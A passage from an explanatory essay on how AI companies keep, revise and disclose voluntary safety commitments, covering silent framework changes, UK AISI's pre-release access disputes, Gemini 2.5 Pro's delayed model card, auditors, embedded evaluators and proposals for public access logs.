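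Companies can also change a promise after making it. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August its framework said only that it "may" do so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies explain such changes by following 710 commitments through the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks. Of the changes that altered what a company had to do, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment.

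Zhu then checked whether the company's own announcement disclosed each change. If a company announces that it has revised its rules on outside testing but does not mention that the testing is now optional, Zhu's strict measure counts the change as silent and the lenient one does not. Under the strict measure, 64 percent of changes were silent, compared with 30 percent under the lenient one. Companies were silent about 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones.

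These figures are less certain than they look. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification, although Anthropic's own frameworks were among those studied. No second person classified the changes independently. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and most of the corrections made companies look more open. The results also depend heavily on the definition of silence, since the two measures differ by 34 points. Even by the lower figure, someone who relies on announcements will miss almost a third of the changes.

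### What public evidence misses

A study of public evidence can miss real sharing. Wang and colleagues gave Google no credit for sharing with governments in 2024, although Politico reported that spring that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to models before release. They looked only at what companies had published themselves, so Politico's report could not count.

Public evidence can also give a company too much credit. The memoranda of August 2024 allowed US AISI to test models, but a company could have signed one without providing a particular model, or without providing it in time. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange jailbreaks with their competitors, but a member may not have sent any. The Forum's successes are also self-reported.

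A score does not show how useful the shared information was. A developer that gives evaluators a version with reduced safeguards for a month may look the same from outside as one that provides the ordinary product for two days. Companies also have good reasons to keep some of what they share private, so a low score does not by itself show that a company broke a promise. It should prompt questions to the company and the testing body.

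*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more harshly that self-reporting is the only check on voluntary commitments, because companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. This was too sweeping even when the paper appeared in April 2026, because UK AISI had already tested many models and published some of its findings. But outsiders are in roughly that position whenever the testing body says nothing, and CAISI has said nothing about most models since June 2026.

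### Britain's missing early access

The 2024 dispute over UK AISI's access began with vague promises. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the companies would share. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak said that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release, but he did not say which models or how long before release the testing would happen.

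The following spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI their models before release. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report said that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to making companies go through burdensome procedures in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

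AISI gave a more positive account in 2024, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies and saying it had tested a frontier model before deployment. But it mentioned only one such model and did not name the developer, so its statement did little to rebut Politico's report.

Politico was probably right about the lack of access, since Clark and Clegg defended it instead of denying it. It is less clear whether the companies had broken a promise, because the public had only Sunak's description of what they had agreed to, and he had reason to make the agreement sound firm.

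The difficulties Clark described were real but solvable within months. Later that year, Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by December the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1. A published agreement that named the models and the minimum testing time would have let outsiders see both the failure in the spring and the improvement by the end of the year.

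### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. It said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that UK AISI was among those that had tested the model.

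Google's distinction is reasonable for a small trial, where a developer may need feedback before it can describe a model properly. It is weaker for a model the public can already use, because people face the same risks whatever the developer calls the release. As Stelling and colleagues note, Google DeepMind had not committed to system cards in its framework. Its critics therefore had to rely on the broader promises of 2023 and 2024.

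Google's reply about UK AISI also did not settle the complaint, because government testing helps officials, but customers still do not learn what the tests found. A useful reply would have included the date the institute received the model and whether it finished testing before the public got access.

California's deadline for transparency reports would now make a three-week delay harder to defend. A company might still argue that an experimental release is not a deployment. Lawmakers could rule out that argument by making the deadline apply as soon as any member of the public can use the model.

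### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The accord gives auditors a formal role but leaves much of it undefined. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. Two auditors could therefore approve companies that meet very different standards.

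Some companies already had plans for outside review. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, G42 promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Like the audits that Illinois will require, Anthropic's review could confirm that the company had sent a report to the government, but it could not show whether the report left out the most worrying result.

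Auditors have asked for clearer rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who do the work badly and charge less. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Both auditors have a commercial interest, and Desai's firm sells the kind of assessment she discusses. Their concern is still sound, because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

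An auditor could also check information sharing directly. Suppose a company promised to give a government agency 200 test results but withheld 20 of them. If the auditor picks 20 of the 200 at random and asks the agency whether it received them, the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the auditor sees the complete list of tests and the agency is willing to answer.

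Embedded evaluators would work inside the company throughout a model's development instead of arriving shortly before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could notice things that a government team with a few days' access would probably miss, such as a test the company ran but left out of its reports, or a dangerous ability that appeared months before launch.

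But embedded evaluators depend on the company that lets them in. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass those staff. The frameworks did not protect evaluators, since all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings. A useful agreement would let evaluators publish a summary without the company's approval, after removing hazardous details. It would also require the company to tell the government if it dismissed the evaluators.

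### Public logs

Keeping a log of what each developer shared would cost much less than hiring an auditor. After every release, the developer could publish, for each testing body, the date access began, how many days it lasted, whether the evaluators had a version with reduced safeguards, and the date they reported back. These entries would reveal nothing about how to attack the model. The log would show, for example, whether UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for weeks or only days before its release.

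Companies have already tried parts of this. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. They recommend that companies publish a progress report within six months of making a promise. Zhu would also require companies to list every change to a framework. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, but a company can give a good general reason without mentioning each promise it dropped. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of recent changes to its main safety policy, so listing changes is feasible.

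A developer could still leave an awkward entry out of its log, so the testing body should keep one too. Outsiders could then compare the two logs. If the developer listed 30 days of access and the testing body listed 12, someone would have to explain the difference.

For confidential reports, the log could include a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long report from the hash alone. The developer would publish the hash on the day it sent the report, and the agency would confirm that its copy produced the same one. If a dispute arose two years later, an auditor could check that nobody had altered the report since. A matching hash would not show that the report was complete or true, so the auditor would still have to compare the report with the developer's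 test records.

### Signs that sharing works

Someone without access to confidential material can look for these signs:

- The testing body confirms that it had the model before release and says for how long.
- The system card appears on release day and includes outside findings that embarrass the developer.
- The developer names something it changed because of a finding, and the evaluator confirms that the change worked.
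- The testing body publishes criticism and still receives the developer's next model.
- The developer announces a missed promise, with a reason and a new date, before a journalist discovers it.
- Each new version of a safety framework comes with a list of every promise the company has weakened or removed.
- The company publishes the auditor's name and remit, and explains who can dismiss the auditor.
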